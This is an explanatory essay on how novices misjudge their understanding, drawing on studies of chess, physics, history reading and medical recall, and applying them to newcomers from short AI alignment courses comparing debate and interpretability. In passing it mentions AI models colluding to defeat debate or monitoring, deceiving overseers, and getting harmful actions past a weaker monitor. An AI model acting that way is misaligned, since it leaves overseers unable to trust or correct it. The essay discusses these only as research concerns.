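# Novice-expert differences and the illusion of understanding in newcomers to AI alignment

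## Introductory alignment courses and the opinions people take from them

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to try to do what their makers intend. Many people enter the field through a short course, often five to eight weeks long, that introduces them to most of its main approaches. Some finish with firm views about which approaches will work. Psychologists have studied for decades how beginners in other subjects judge their own knowledge, and their experiments are relevant to how much weight such views deserve.

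Even the definition of alignment is unsettled. The one above comes from *What is AI alignment?*, an article by BlueDot Impact, a philanthropically funded organisation that runs AI safety courses. The article also lists ten definitions that other researchers and companies use. In one specific context, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses the term to mean only that models are not scheming. IBM defines it as encoding human values into language models to make them helpful, safe and reliable. A model could meet Greenblatt's definition and still fall well short of IBM's.

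A research agenda is a programme of work with a shared method and account of how it would help make AI systems safe. The field has several agendas because much of the worry concerns systems more capable than any that researchers can study now, so researchers have to guess where problems will arise, and their guesses differ. Some work on the feedback that shapes a model in training, others inspect the finished model, and others try to limit the damage if it misbehaves.

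The case for how a research agenda would help is usually a chain of steps. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of such agendas, has an entry on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, with an estimated 2 to 20 full-time researchers. They would have to find techniques that supervise a stronger model better than current human feedback does, track whether the techniques fail as models improve, and then use them to keep the stronger systems aligned. A reader can accept the early steps and doubt the last one, so calling the whole agenda "promising" or "unpromising" is rather imprecise. The boundaries between agendas are also loose. One paper in that entry is about combining weak supervision with debate, which usually counts as a separate agenda.

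### What a newcomer does in a course

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour course that runs over six days or six weeks. For each of the six units, participants do two to three hours of reading and writing, then join about eight peers for a two-hour video discussion led by a facilitator whom BlueDot describes as an AI safety expert. Participants need a rough understanding of how developers train a language model, which a two-hour preparatory course covers. The course outline in BlueDot's *Unit 1* starts with the technical problem, then covers training methods, evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour), interpretability and defences. In the last unit, participants spend 1 hour 50 minutes on a part called "Choose your focus" and another hour writing a one-page document.

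The course from MAIA, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, takes less time. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group that meets weekly in small sections, with no work between meetings. It also covers more ground, including forecasting, American export controls and liability law as well as technical material. One week covers debate, monitoring, resampling and other ways of overseeing AI systems, and another covers both interpretability and evaluations.

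Both are examples of survey reading, or reading short accounts of many approaches in a field without working in any of them. Teachers know that this trades depth for breadth. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, boazbarak (2025), a part-time Harvard professor and OpenAI researcher, calls his semester-long class a "tasting menu" and says that many of its topics deserve their own course, though he isn't sure he wants to change that. He has a group of students run a small experiment for each lecture, so they do some of the work as well as the reading.

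BlueDot's older course left more time for this. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*, which BlueDot advertised for October 2024, had eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week project. At about five hours a week, it took about 60 hours, twice as long as the current course. (BlueDot still offers project work, but as a separate programme that participants apply for afterwards.) The older course also set more reading on individual agendas. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* assigned 1 hour 40 minutes of reading on scalable oversight, the family of methods for helping people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily judge, and the list included the original paper on debate. In the current course, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* requires 25 minutes of reading for a part that covers scalable oversight along with other techniques, and everything specifically about debate is optional.

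BlueDot told applicants to the older course that a facilitator would help them "develop your own views on each topic". For the current technical course, it offers a "map" of the field and help in finding the problems each participant is best placed to work on. That sounds more modest, but choosing a problem still requires some opinion about which ones are worth the effort. BlueDot also still promises opinions elsewhere, saying that people will leave its 25-hour *AGI Strategy* course "with an opinion on which threats matter" and with early views on solutions. This is advertising copy, so the wording shouldn't be read too closely, but the organisers do want people to finish a survey course with an opinion.

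The older course's discussion plans show how such opinions could form. In the second session of BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024), participants get five minutes to vote on statements such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs", and are told that they don't need much evidence and can go by their gut response. They then spend 25 minutes discussing, in pairs and as a group, why they voted differently. Two sessions later they get a much more demanding task, in which each participant learns about an oversight method from a partner in seven minutes and must be able to explain from memory how it works, why it might fail, and how much it would help in the best case.

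### A newcomer with an opinion

In an invented example that later sections will return to, a software engineer finishes a six-week course much like BlueDot's current one. When a friend asks what she thought of it, she says interpretability is a dead end and debate is more promising.

Interpretability researchers study a trained model's internal computations to find which parts of the network represent particular concepts and how those parts combine to produce an output. If they succeed, people could check whether a model is deceiving them by looking inside it, without relying on what it writes.

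In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may know less about the question than they do. Each debater is meant to expose the other's false claims, so that people can give sound feedback on questions too hard for them to settle alone.

The course outline allots 2 hours 35 minutes to interpretability, including exercises, and the current version of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* lists an hour of required reading for the larger part of it. She would have read much less about debate. BlueDot Impact's required article introducing debate covers five approaches and gives this one roughly 600 words, or two to three minutes of reading. The article describes the state of research as of early 2024. That part of the course also includes an hour of exercises, which she may or may not have spent on debate. If she skipped the optional material, she knows less about debate, the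 agenda she prefers, than about interpretability.

The short texts also give a careful reader reasons to doubt debate. BlueDot's writers warn that the truth may not be the more persuasive side, that some arguments may not break into pieces a person can judge, and that the two models could collude. A separate explainer, BlueDot Impact's *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?*, compares the judge to a jury, whose members needn't be experts in law or forensics. It also reports a 2024 experiment in which weaker models judged debates between stronger ones and found the true answer 76% of the time, against a baseline of 48%. A newcomer could remember the jury and the 76% without knowing what the questions were or what the judges could see.

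Much of specialists' work on debate concerns its assumptions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, sets out the method's value along with the assumptions and further research it would need to work. A person who calls debate promising is relying on those assumptions, whether or not she knows what they are.

Her verdict that interpretability is a dead end may have a different origin. The introductory texts would give her some support for it. BlueDot Impact's *Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability* explains that a single artificial neuron often responds to unrelated things (one in a vision model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars), which makes it hard to say what any neuron represents. It ends with an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that people understand about 3% of how these models operate. She could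 also have picked up the verdict from someone else. The readings in MAIA's *Week 6* end with Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. As MAIA summarises his position, interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and belongs among several layers of defence. She could misremember this as "interpretability is a dead end", which isn't what he holds. A method that is unreliable by itself can still be useful as one of several layers. MAIA asks participants to give the strongest case both for and against relying on interpretability, which would probably expose the mistake.

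An inside view is an opinion someone holds because she has worked through the reasons herself. Deference is adopting an opinion because someone better placed to judge holds it. Deference is often sensible, and most people hold most of their scientific beliefs that way. It becomes a problem when someone defers without noticing and mistakes the opinion for an inside view. She will then defend it as her own conclusion, and she won't ask whether the person she got it from was well placed to judge or whether she has remembered the claim correctly.

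### Understanding, confidence and calibration

Here, a novice is someone with little or no practice in a domain, and an expert has worked in it long enough to do its characteristic tasks well. The domain can be narrow, so a researcher with ten years in interpretability may be close to a novice about debate.

Understanding means being able to explain how something works, predict what it will do in a new case, and apply it to a new problem. A person can remember that debate involves two AIs and a judge without being able to do any of these things. The earliest debate experiment offers a way to test this. OpenAI had two programs take turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, also a program, which saw only six pixels in all. One debater tried to get the judge to name the right digit, and the other tried to get it to name a wrong one. In one version, both had to declare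 in advance which digit they were arguing for. Someone who understands debate can explain that this rule should hamper the dishonest debater because, without it, that debater can argue for whichever wrong digit fits the visible pixels. She can also predict roughly what would happen if the judge saw fewer pixels, and she can apply the idea to arguments in words by asking what declaring an answer in advance would mean there.

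Confidence is how sure a person is of being right, and experimenters often ask for it as a number from 0 to 100. Calibration is the fit between how confident people are and how well they actually perform. A common way to measure the misfit is to subtract the test score from the average confidence:

bias = average confidence − percentage of answers correct

Suppose the newcomer answers 20 questions about the two agendas and says after each how sure she is. Her confidence averages 65 out of 100, and she gets 10 questions right, or 50%. Her bias is 65 − 50 = +15. A positive bias indicates overestimation, which is believing one's performance or knowledge to be better than a test shows, and a negative bias indicates underestimation.

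The average can hide differences between questions. Suppose she gave a confidence of 75 on 12 of the questions and 50 on the other 8, which averages 65, and got half of each group right. She was then 25 points too confident where she felt fairly sure, while her confidence matched her accuracy where she felt she was guessing. Worse, she was no more likely to be correct when she felt fairly sure. A classmate with the same score who put 50 on every question would have a bias of zero, but his confidence wouldn't distinguish his correct answers from his wrong ones either.

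People use the word "overconfidence" for three things: overestimating one's own performance, thinking oneself better than others, and being too certain. A person can show one without the others, and an experiment can provide evidence of one without providing evidence of the others. On a very hard test, the newcomer might guess that she scored 40% when she scored 30%, and also guess that her classmates averaged 50%. She has overestimated herself while placing herself below the group. Excessive certainty shows when people give a range. If she says she is 90% sure that her score is between 60% and 70%, she may well be claiming more precision than she has, whether the range is centered too high, too low or correctly.

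The subtraction also needs an answer key. One exists for questions such as what a circuit is in a neural network, or why collusion would undermine a debate. None exists yet for whether debate is more promising than interpretability, which experts disagree about, so nobody can score the newcomer's verdict. An examiner could instead check whether her confidence matches her grounds: how much of each agenda she can explain, predict and apply, and, where she has deferred to someone, how good her reasons are for trusting that person. She might be right about debate on poor grounds, or she might have better grounds than she thinks, since beginners can also underestimate themselves.

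## How experts and novices see the same problem

Experts know more than novices, and they also organise what they know differently. When psychologists gave both groups the same chess position, physics problem or historical document, the experts noticed different things in it and grouped those things differently. Someone who surveys AI alignment by reading short texts for a few weeks can therefore learn plenty of facts without learning to organise them as an expert would.

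### What experts see in a position or a problem

In the best-known experiment, from *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) gave a chess master, a good amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at a position, then asked them to rebuild it from memory on an empty board. Each position came from the middle of a game between strong players and had 24 to 26 pieces. On the first try, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4.

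Chase and Simon also scattered pieces over the board at random, and there the master's advantage disappeared, which suggests that chess masters don't simply have better memories. All three players did worse on the random boards than the beginner had done on the real ones. Simon (1973) puts the average for random boards at three or four pieces for everyone from master to novice.

Chase and Simon explained this with the idea of a chunk, a group of pieces that a player sees as one familiar arrangement. They assumed that anyone, master or not, can hold only about five items in mind for a few seconds. A beginner may need one item for each piece and so remembers four or five pieces. A master may see a castled king and the pawns in front of it as a single item. Five chunks of four pieces make 20 pieces, roughly what masters recall. The idea also fits an earlier finding by the Dutch psychologist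 Adriaan de Groot that masters considered no more moves than weaker players did, but considered better ones, as if good moves came to mind when they looked at the board.

The study tested only one player at each level, so the exact numbers don't mean much. The master also did better on a second set of real positions, putting back 81% of the pieces, against 49% for the amateur and 33% for the beginner. The result for random boards needs some correction, because in later experiments strong players generally kept some advantage even on those, though a much smaller one than on real positions. Chunking can probably explain this, since a random board will contain a few familiar arrangements by chance and a master knows more of them.

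Chess experts see groups where novices see separate pieces, and research on physics problems shows more clearly what the members of such groups have in common. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems by how similar their solutions would be, without solving them. The undergraduates tended to sort by the objects in the problem, putting all the ramp problems together, for example, while the doctoral students tended to sort by the physical law they would use to solve it. Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, gives "incline" and "pendulum" as typical novice labels in this line of research, and "energy conservation" as a typical expert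 label.

Psychologists distinguish a problem's surface features, which are its objects and wording, from its deep structure or deep features, which are the principle that solves it. Suppose one problem asks what force holds a block still on a ramp, another asks how fast a block is moving when it reaches the bottom of a smooth ramp, and a third asks how fast a ball swinging on a string is moving at its lowest point. A novice would probably group the two ramp problems. An expert would group the sliding block with the swinging ball, because conservation of energy solves both. (*Teaching the science of learning* has a similar trio.) The novice's grouping is accurate, since both problems contain ramps, but it doesn't help her solve either.

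The difference between novices and experts isn't always clear-cut. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh gave a sorting task to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each and compared their results with those of graduate students and others. The results of students in the calculus-based introductory course overlapped heavily with those of the graduate students. Evidently, some beginners sort by principle quite early, while some people with years of training still don't do it reliably.

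### Reading rival accounts of one event

People who write about alignment agendas often have a view about which agenda is best, and their accounts can conflict, whereas nobody arranges a chess position to persuade the person looking at it. The closest comparison is an experiment on how people read history.

Wineburg (1991), in *Historical Problem Solving*, asked eight historians and eight high school seniors to think aloud while reading documents about the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolutionary War in 1775. The documents included a sworn statement by 34 colonial militiamen, diary entries, a London newspaper story, a 1963 school textbook passage and an extract from a novel. The documents conflicted on important details, including who fired first. Each reader also ranked the documents by trustworthiness.

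In *On the Reading of Historical Texts*, Wineburg (1991) describes students who had all taken four years of history and knew more of it than a national sample of their peers. They had little trouble finding a document's main idea or answering questions about what it said, but they rarely asked what its author was trying to achieve.

The textbook passage shows the difference best. In it, a handful of farmers bar the way of the British troops, stand their ground when ordered to disperse, and are then shot at. The historians ranked this passage as the least trustworthy of the eight documents, below even the novel. They had good reason, since neither the British nor the American accounts from the time describe the militiamen as standing their ground. One student with perfect grades ranked it the most trustworthy, saying it was "just reporting the facts". Another called it "straight information".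 No student pointed out that the passage first calls the colonists "embattled farmers", then "rebels" in quotation marks, and finally patriots without quotation marks.

Wineburg identified three habits that set the historians apart. One is sourcing, which means considering who produced a document, and how, when judging its value as evidence. The historians looked at the source before reading the text 98% of the time, compared with 31% for the students.

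Corroboration means checking a detail against other documents before accepting it. One historian read that the colonists had been drawn up in "regular order" and remembered an earlier description of their formation. He turned back to that description, saw that it came from the novel, laughed and discarded it. One of the students had also been suspicious of the novel when he first read it, but by the last document his understanding of the battle had come to include details from it.

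Contextualisation means placing a document and the events it describes in their time and place. One document was a letter that Joseph Warren, a Massachusetts leader, sent to London nine days after the battle. Warren described the bloodshed as revenge on Massachusetts for refusing, "with her sister colonies", to submit to slavery. A specialist in the period knew that the colonies were struggling to stay united, so he read the phrase as an appeal to the other colonies as well as a complaint to Britain, although Warren didn't mention any disunity.

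Wineburg concluded that the historians and the students had different beliefs about what a text is. The students read the documents for the information in them, while the historians read them as things that particular people had written for a purpose. The historians' greater knowledge of the Revolution could alone have explained why they did better, but Wineburg could partly check this because four of the eight weren't specialists in American history. One, a medievalist, could answer only a third of a short set of factual questions about the period, and two of the students knew more of the answers than one of the historians did. Yet the medievalist read Warren's letter much as the specialists did. He noticed that it professed loyalty to the king while blaming the king's government, and that this was a way of winning over readers in England.

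Experts ask better questions about a document, but they can still misread it. Wineburg points out that some of the historians' readings may have been wrong. Two of them took the word "peasants" in the diary of the president of Yale as a sign of class contempt, but it could also have meant just people who worked on the land.

A later experiment better shows how much a historian can do outside his specialty. Wineburg (1998), in *Reading Abraham Lincoln*, gave two history professors seven documents bearing on Lincoln's views about race. One professor had spent his career on Lincoln and the Civil War. The other worked on different parts of American history, though he had covered the Civil War in his doctoral exams. Of the specialist's comments, 61% put the documents into some kind of context, compared with 31% of the other professor's. The non-specialist commented more on himself, including his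 own confusion (18% of his comments, against 9% of the specialist's). He got lost in the details, but he kept asking questions and didn't settle for a simple answer. After almost two hours, he reached roughly the interpretation the specialist had started with.

This is only somewhat encouraging for people who read outside their field. The non-specialist's skills carried over, but they only brought him to where his colleague began. The study also had only two participants.

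The habits carry over less well to very different material. Wineburg and his colleague McGrew compared historians, students and professional fact checkers as they judged websites, and the fact checkers did better than the historians (Stanford News, 2017). Even historians who left a site to see what others said about it often clicked the top search result, while fact checkers looked through the results before choosing one. Newcomers to alignment do much of their reading online, so fact checkers may be the better model for them.

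Neither passing exams in a subject nor teaching it seems to be enough to produce these habits. Cowgill and Waring (2017), in *Historical Thinking*, repeated the Lexington task with seven social studies teachers and six students, all of whom had passed an advanced exam in American history. They counted sourcing only if a reader considered the source before reading anything else. The teachers did this three times in total and the students never did. One student decided that an account came from the colonists, then reached the citation at the end and found that a British officer had written it. Both groups compared documents much more often, for example on who fired first. The strict definition slightly understates the teachers' sourcing, since several questioned a source after reading the document. The study included no historians, so it can't show how far the teachers were from expert readers.

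The software engineer who left her course preferring debate to interpretability could use all three habits without knowing much more about machine learning. For sourcing, she would ask who wrote each account and whether they work on the method they describe. To corroborate the 76% result for debate, she would check whether other experiments agree with it. To contextualise it, she would find out which models the experimenters used and what the judges were allowed to see. Like the medievalist, she would have good questions but few of the facts a specialist would use to answer them.

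She might also become less sure of her verdict. Wineburg notes that in the Lexington study the historians kept doubting and qualifying their interpretations, while the students formed theirs quickly and typically never revisited them. "Interpretability is a dead end" sounds more like the students, although plenty of experts say such things in conversation too.

### Why remembering the details proves little

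Research on doctors gives a reason to be careful about judging what someone got from a course by asking what she remembers.

Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993), in *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, asked people at different stages of medical training to study a description of a patient and then write down what they could remember. People in the middle of their training remembered more than both novices and experts, a pattern psychologists call the intermediate effect. Using recall to measure expertise would therefore have ranked these students above experienced doctors.

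Schmidt (2007), in *How expertise develops in medicine*, attributes the effect to how students at this stage work through a case. They have learned a good deal about how disease disturbs the body, but they don't yet recognise which symptoms go together, so they try to connect each symptom separately to the biology they know. This is slow and error-prone, but it leaves them with a detailed memory of the case.

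On this account, experts have "encapsulated" the biology, packing many steps of explanation into a single concept. A student who reads about a fever, a racing pulse and falling blood pressure may work out how an infection could cause each one, while an experienced doctor may simply think "septic shock" and forget the exact readings. If the students' better memory comes from this extra work, it should disappear when they don't have time to do it. Schmidt and Boshuizen found that it did when they limited the time to study the case.

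In the chess experiment, by contrast, the master remembered the most, probably because the task was different. The chess players had five seconds to look at a position and then had to reproduce it, so seeing it in chunks helped directly. A doctor reading a case at leisure mainly wants to know what is wrong with the patient, and many of the details stop mattering once that is clear.

The intermediate effect doesn't always appear. *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall* (1998) describes a study that largely followed the earlier one. Medical students in their second, fourth and sixth years and specialists in internal medicine each read four cases, for between 30 seconds and three minutes. The more expert groups made more accurate diagnoses, as expected, but recall showed no intermediate effect. Eberhard, Klomp and colleagues (2009) did find the effect in dentistry.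 Fifth-year students wrote down more than either younger students or experts, although the more experienced people were better at diagnosis.

Recall peaks in the middle of training in some studies but not in others. The studies that found a peak are enough to show that a person can remember more of a case than an expert does and still understand it less well.

After a six-week course, the engineer is much closer to a novice than to a fifth-year dental student, so there is no particular reason to expect the intermediate effect in her. But the warning about recall still applies. She may be able to list all five approaches in her introductory article, along with the percentages, while a debate researcher who skimmed the same article might remember only that it left out an assumption he considers important. Her longer list wouldn't mean she understood debate better than he does.

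### Learning by contrast

Novices become experts mostly through years of work, and tests and practice also help. But in some experiments, beginners began to notice deeper features sooner when they compared different cases.

*A Time for Telling* (Schwartz and Bransford, 1998) examines why explanations often fail to help beginners. A good explanation draws distinctions, and a beginner may not know enough to see why they matter. Schwartz and Bransford gave one group of college students simplified data from classic psychology experiments and asked them to find and graph the important patterns. These students then heard a lecture that explained the experiments. Another group summarised a chapter about the same experiments before hearing the same lecture.

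About a week later, Schwartz and Bransford asked the students to predict the results of a new, hypothetical experiment. Those who had analysed the data before the lecture made better predictions than those who had summarised the chapter. Students who analysed the data twice but had no lecture also did worse than the first group, so the lecture was still necessary. Working through the cases first seems to have prepared students to understand the lecture.

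Many introductory courses ask people to do something close to summarising a chapter and then discussing it, which was the less effective method here.

Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, studied the order in which people see examples. They showed students six paintings by each of 12 fairly obscure artists. Some artists' paintings came all in a row, while others' were mixed in with work by different artists. The students then saw new paintings and had to say which of the artists had painted each one.

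The students did better when the artists were mixed than when they saw each artist's paintings in a row. Kornell and Bjork had expected the reverse, since seeing the paintings in a row should make it easier to see what an artist's works have in common. The students also rated paintings in a row as more effective, even after they had taken the test.

Mixing the artists may have helped for two reasons. It puts time between two paintings by the same person, and spreading out study often helps memory. It also puts different artists next to each other, which makes their differences easier to see. Another group of experimenters tried to separate these explanations, using three of the same artists. They kept each artist's paintings together but put unrelated cartoons between them, which added time without adding comparison. This didn't help, but mixing the artists did, as did showing paintings by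 several artists at once. The comparison therefore seems to matter more than the delay.

These experiments are the best argument for survey reading. Someone who joins an interpretability team straight away will read one interpretability paper after another, like the students who saw six paintings by one artist in a row. She will learn what the papers have in common, but she may not notice the assumptions they all rely on. For example, debate needs a judge who can follow the arguments, while interpretability doesn't. Someone who reads about both together is more likely to notice this difference and ask what happens when the arguments get too hard for the judge to follow.

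Whether a real course has this benefit depends on how it arranges the material. If participants read about debate two weeks before interpretability, with other topics in between, they may never compare the two. That would be more like the cartoons than the mixed paintings. MAIA's shared week on debate and monitoring and the paired explanations in BlueDot's older course at least give participants a chance to compare. Schwartz and Bransford's approach would go further. Before reading any explanation of the methods, participants might get three examples of a model misbehaving and have to work out which ones would be caught by debate, which by interpretability and which by monitoring.

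The benefit may not be as large in alignment. The art students saw six paintings by each artist, and there was a correct answer about who had painted each new one. A newcomer to alignment may read only one or two short texts about an agenda, and she could easily mistake a quirk of one author's writing for a feature of the whole agenda. The painting study also tested whether people could recognise a style, which is much easier than judging whether a research method will work. Schwartz and Bransford's task is a closer match, because their students had to predict the outcome of an experiment they hadn't seen.

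### How a newcomer might group the agendas

If alignment is anything like physics, newcomers and experts should also sort research agendas differently. A newcomer might group them by laboratory, with everything from Anthropic together, or by technique, with all the methods in which one AI checks another together. An expert would be more likely to group them by what each assumes about future AI systems.

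Debate, monitoring and using weaker models to train stronger ones show how the results could differ. In one form of monitoring, a trusted weaker model watches the work of an untrusted stronger one and flags anything suspicious. Someone sorting by technique might group debate with monitoring, because both use one AI to expose what another is doing wrong.

An expert might instead put debate with the work on weaker models training stronger ones. Both are meant to give a system good feedback on tasks its supervisor can't fully judge, and both need to keep working as the system gets further ahead. Monitoring can be useful even if the training has failed and the stronger model is untrustworthy, but it depends on the model not yet being able to get harmful actions past the monitor. Another expert might sort the three by what would happen if the models colluded, which could defeat both debate and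 monitoring.

The grouping would affect how the engineer argues for her opinion. If she thinks of debate and interpretability as two techniques, she will probably compare how impressive their results look so far. If she thinks about their assumptions, she has to ask which are more likely to hold for systems that don't exist yet. And if she comes to believe that future systems will be able to mislead any weaker supervisor, she has to count that against both debate and using weaker models to train stronger ones. It is less of a problem for interpretability, at least if its methods work on such systems.

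No one appears to have tested the prediction about how newcomers and experts would sort the agendas. A psychologist could do so by writing short descriptions of agendas that would be grouped differently by laboratory and technique than by assumptions. Course participants and experienced researchers would then sort the descriptions, as the physics students sorted problems. The course participants might do better than expected, since some introductory texts state an agenda's assumptions explicitly.

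The results would be harder to interpret than in physics. Conservation of energy solves the sliding-block problem, which is a good reason to call the experts' grouping better. Alignment researchers disagree about which assumptions matter, and it's a separate question whether they are experts in the same sense as physicists. If ten of them sorted the descriptions in ten different ways, newcomers would have no expert pattern to match.

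## Why people overrate their ability to explain how things work

If the friend then asked the software engineer whether she understands how debate works, she would probably say yes, more or less. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported asking people the same kind of question about zippers, speedometers and helicopters. People typically claim a moderate understanding, then lower their rating after trying to write an explanation. The drop is evidence that they overrated how well they could explain how these things work, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth.

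### The original experiment

Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as can openers and zippers, and later had to explain four of them, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a 2024 paper on the illusion. The rest of the experiment went like this:

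1. Participants wrote a causal explanation of the device, step by step and in as much detail as they could. They then rated again how well they had understood it at the start.
2. They answered a diagnostic question about something experts consider central to how the device works, and rated themselves again. In a later version with a hand-operated air pump, the question was how pulling the handle makes air enter the chamber.
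3. They read a short explanation by an expert and, in light of it, rated their original understanding once more.
4. They rated how well they understood the device now that they had read the explanation.

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, writes that participants' ratings of their original understanding dropped sharply during the experiment, and that they were often shocked at how little they knew. The last rating, made after the expert's explanation, rose again, so participants hadn't simply become more pessimistic about everything. The first group was only 16 Yale graduate students, but Rozenblit and Keil got similar results from undergraduates. When they warned people that they would be tested, ratings still fell, but by less.

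Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, also found the illusion in children as young as second grade, who overrated how well they could explain devices. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. They tested whether power makes the illusion worse and found only a small effect.

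The fall in ratings can be small, however. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had 240 people recruited online rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. The average rating for the explained device fell from 3.99 to 3.60. The researchers did not ask a diagnostic question or show an expert explanation, which may partly explain the small fall.

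A fall in ratings is also harder to interpret than a low test score. Someone who goes from 5 to 3 may have overestimated her understanding at first, or she may be underestimating it now. The diagnostic question and the expert's explanation help by giving her an external standard to compare her understanding with.

### Explanations, facts, procedures and stories

Rozenblit and Keil tested whether people overrate their explanations in particular or their knowledge in general. They also took ratings before and after a test for facts (such as national capitals), procedures (such as making an international phone call) and narratives (the plots of films). According to the summary in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011), there was no illusion for procedures, and the illusion for facts and narratives was much smaller than for devices.

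Later experiments support only part of this. Meyers's doctoral thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, found the illusion for familiar film plots but, again, not for common procedures. The result for procedures therefore looks fairly solid, but the claim that people can judge how well they know a story looks weaker.

In debate, two AI systems state their answers, take turns arguing, and wait for a judge to choose. The engineer could probably recite this procedure and would be right to think she could. She is more likely to overrate her ability to explain why it should lead the judge to the true answer. If she says only that she "understands debate", that could be true of the procedure but far from true of the explanation.

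### Four proposed causes

Rozenblit and Keil suggested four reasons why explanations mislead people more than facts or recipes do.

People may mistake what they can see in an object for what they know about it. Someone looking at a bicycle can work out how the pedals drive the back wheel because the chain is visible. She may think she knows this, although plenty of people go wrong when they draw the chain from memory. Similarly, a newcomer reading an article about debate can answer most questions about it by glancing at the page, so she has little chance to notice which answers she couldn't give without the article.

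People may also mistake knowledge of one level for knowledge of the level below. In Ylikoski's example, a person can say that a car's brakes slow it down, but the brakes consist of lines and pads, each with its own workings. Finding out what a part is for can come with a rush of insight, and the person may assume that she also understands the parts inside it. Everyday language encourages this mistake. As *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, and would be surprised to hear about radio waves. The equivalent for debate is "each AI exposes the other's false claims", which explains what the debaters are for but not how they find the false claims, or why the judge would believe the debater who has found one.

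Explanations have no obvious end, either. Someone asked for the capital of Peru can tell in a second whether they can come up with "Lima". An explanation of a zipper could stop at the slider, the shape of the teeth or the properties of the metal. Since people don't know what a finished explanation would look like, they can't easily test whether they have one. Wilson and Marsh, in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, asked people to rate features of the explanations they had just written, and linked the fall in people's ratings of their own knowledge to how complete they thought their explanations were. This suggests that writing an explanation helps partly because people can then see that it is incomplete.

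The last proposed cause is lack of practice. People retell films and follow recipes all the time, and they quickly notice when they get stuck. They seldom explain how a zipper works, so they have no record of past failures to judge themselves by. Participants in alignment courses may talk a lot about which agendas they like without ever having to explain one. BlueDot's older course is an exception, since one exercise had people explain an oversight method from memory.

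All four causes would make people worse at rating explanations than procedures, so the difference between the two can't show which cause matters most. The list is also incomplete. Meyers and colleagues mention evidence that people overrate their understanding more when a topic seems like something they ought to know, as AI safety might to someone who wants to work in it. They also say that nobody has established how the illusion works.

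### Feeling that one knows what others know

Other people's knowledge may also lead people to overrate their own. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb described invented natural phenomena to people, such as a new kind of glowing rock, without explaining them. People rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists could explain the phenomenon than when they read that scientists couldn't yet, even though they had learned nothing more about how it worked. The difference went away when the scientists were keeping their explanation secret, which suggests that people count knowledge as partly theirs if they could access it.

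Evidence that the illusion replicates is limited. Rabb and Sloman, with another colleague, later reported a similar effect for public policies, but they used different material and had helped come up with the idea. A large replication of the original experiment by an unconnected laboratory would be better evidence. The illusion seems to be smaller for mental disorders than for devices. That fits the idea, since experts can explain a zipper much more fully than depression, but the two differ in many other ways.

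If the effect is real, modern tools probably make it worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system. The engineer's course could also make her overconfident. She knows that specialists in debate have published papers and that her facilitator could answer most of her questions, but neither fact helps her explain debate to her friend.

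### What people discover when they try to explain

The usual interpretation of the illusion is that people discover specific gaps in their knowledge when they try to explain something. A person starts to write about how a zipper works, realises she has no idea what makes the teeth lock, and lowers her rating of how well she understands it. If this is right, explaining a zipper should not change how well she thinks she understands snow.

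Meyers and colleagues found that it does have an effect. After explaining one thing, people also lowered their ratings for things they hadn't explained. In the second and third experiments, a comparison group explained nothing and instead typed out a description of a bedroom. The falls, in points on the seven-point scale, were as follows:

| Experiment by Meyers and colleagues | The thing explained | The other five things | All six things, after only copying text |
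|---|---|---|---|
| 1: six devices, 240 people | 0.39 | 0.54 | no such group |
| 2: the same devices, 327 people | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3: devices, natural phenomena and economic issues, 264 people | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

The larger drops in ratings for the other things may not mean much, because the pattern varied from one item to another. The last column shows that people lowered their ratings somewhat even when they had only copied out a paragraph, perhaps because being asked the same question twice suggests that the first answer was too high. Experiments without a comparison group therefore exaggerate how much explaining lowers ratings.

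Once we account for this, the evidence that people discover specific gaps is thin. In the second experiment, ratings fell more for the explained device than they did after copying, but the difference was barely significant on a one-sided test. In the third, the two falls were nearly the same size. People who explained how a speedometer works or how snow forms even rated that item higher afterwards, while lowering their ratings for the others. More people also completed the copying task than the explaining task, so some of those who found explaining hardest may have given up. Meyers and colleagues doubt that this accounts for their results, since the effects were smaller in the experiment that lost more people.

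They offer two other interpretations. People may overrate their understanding of each thing separately, but failing to explain one makes them feel ignorant in general. Or they may have no special illusion about explanations, only ordinary overconfidence, which any difficult question can reduce. People rate their knowledge of procedures accurately, which counts against the second interpretation.

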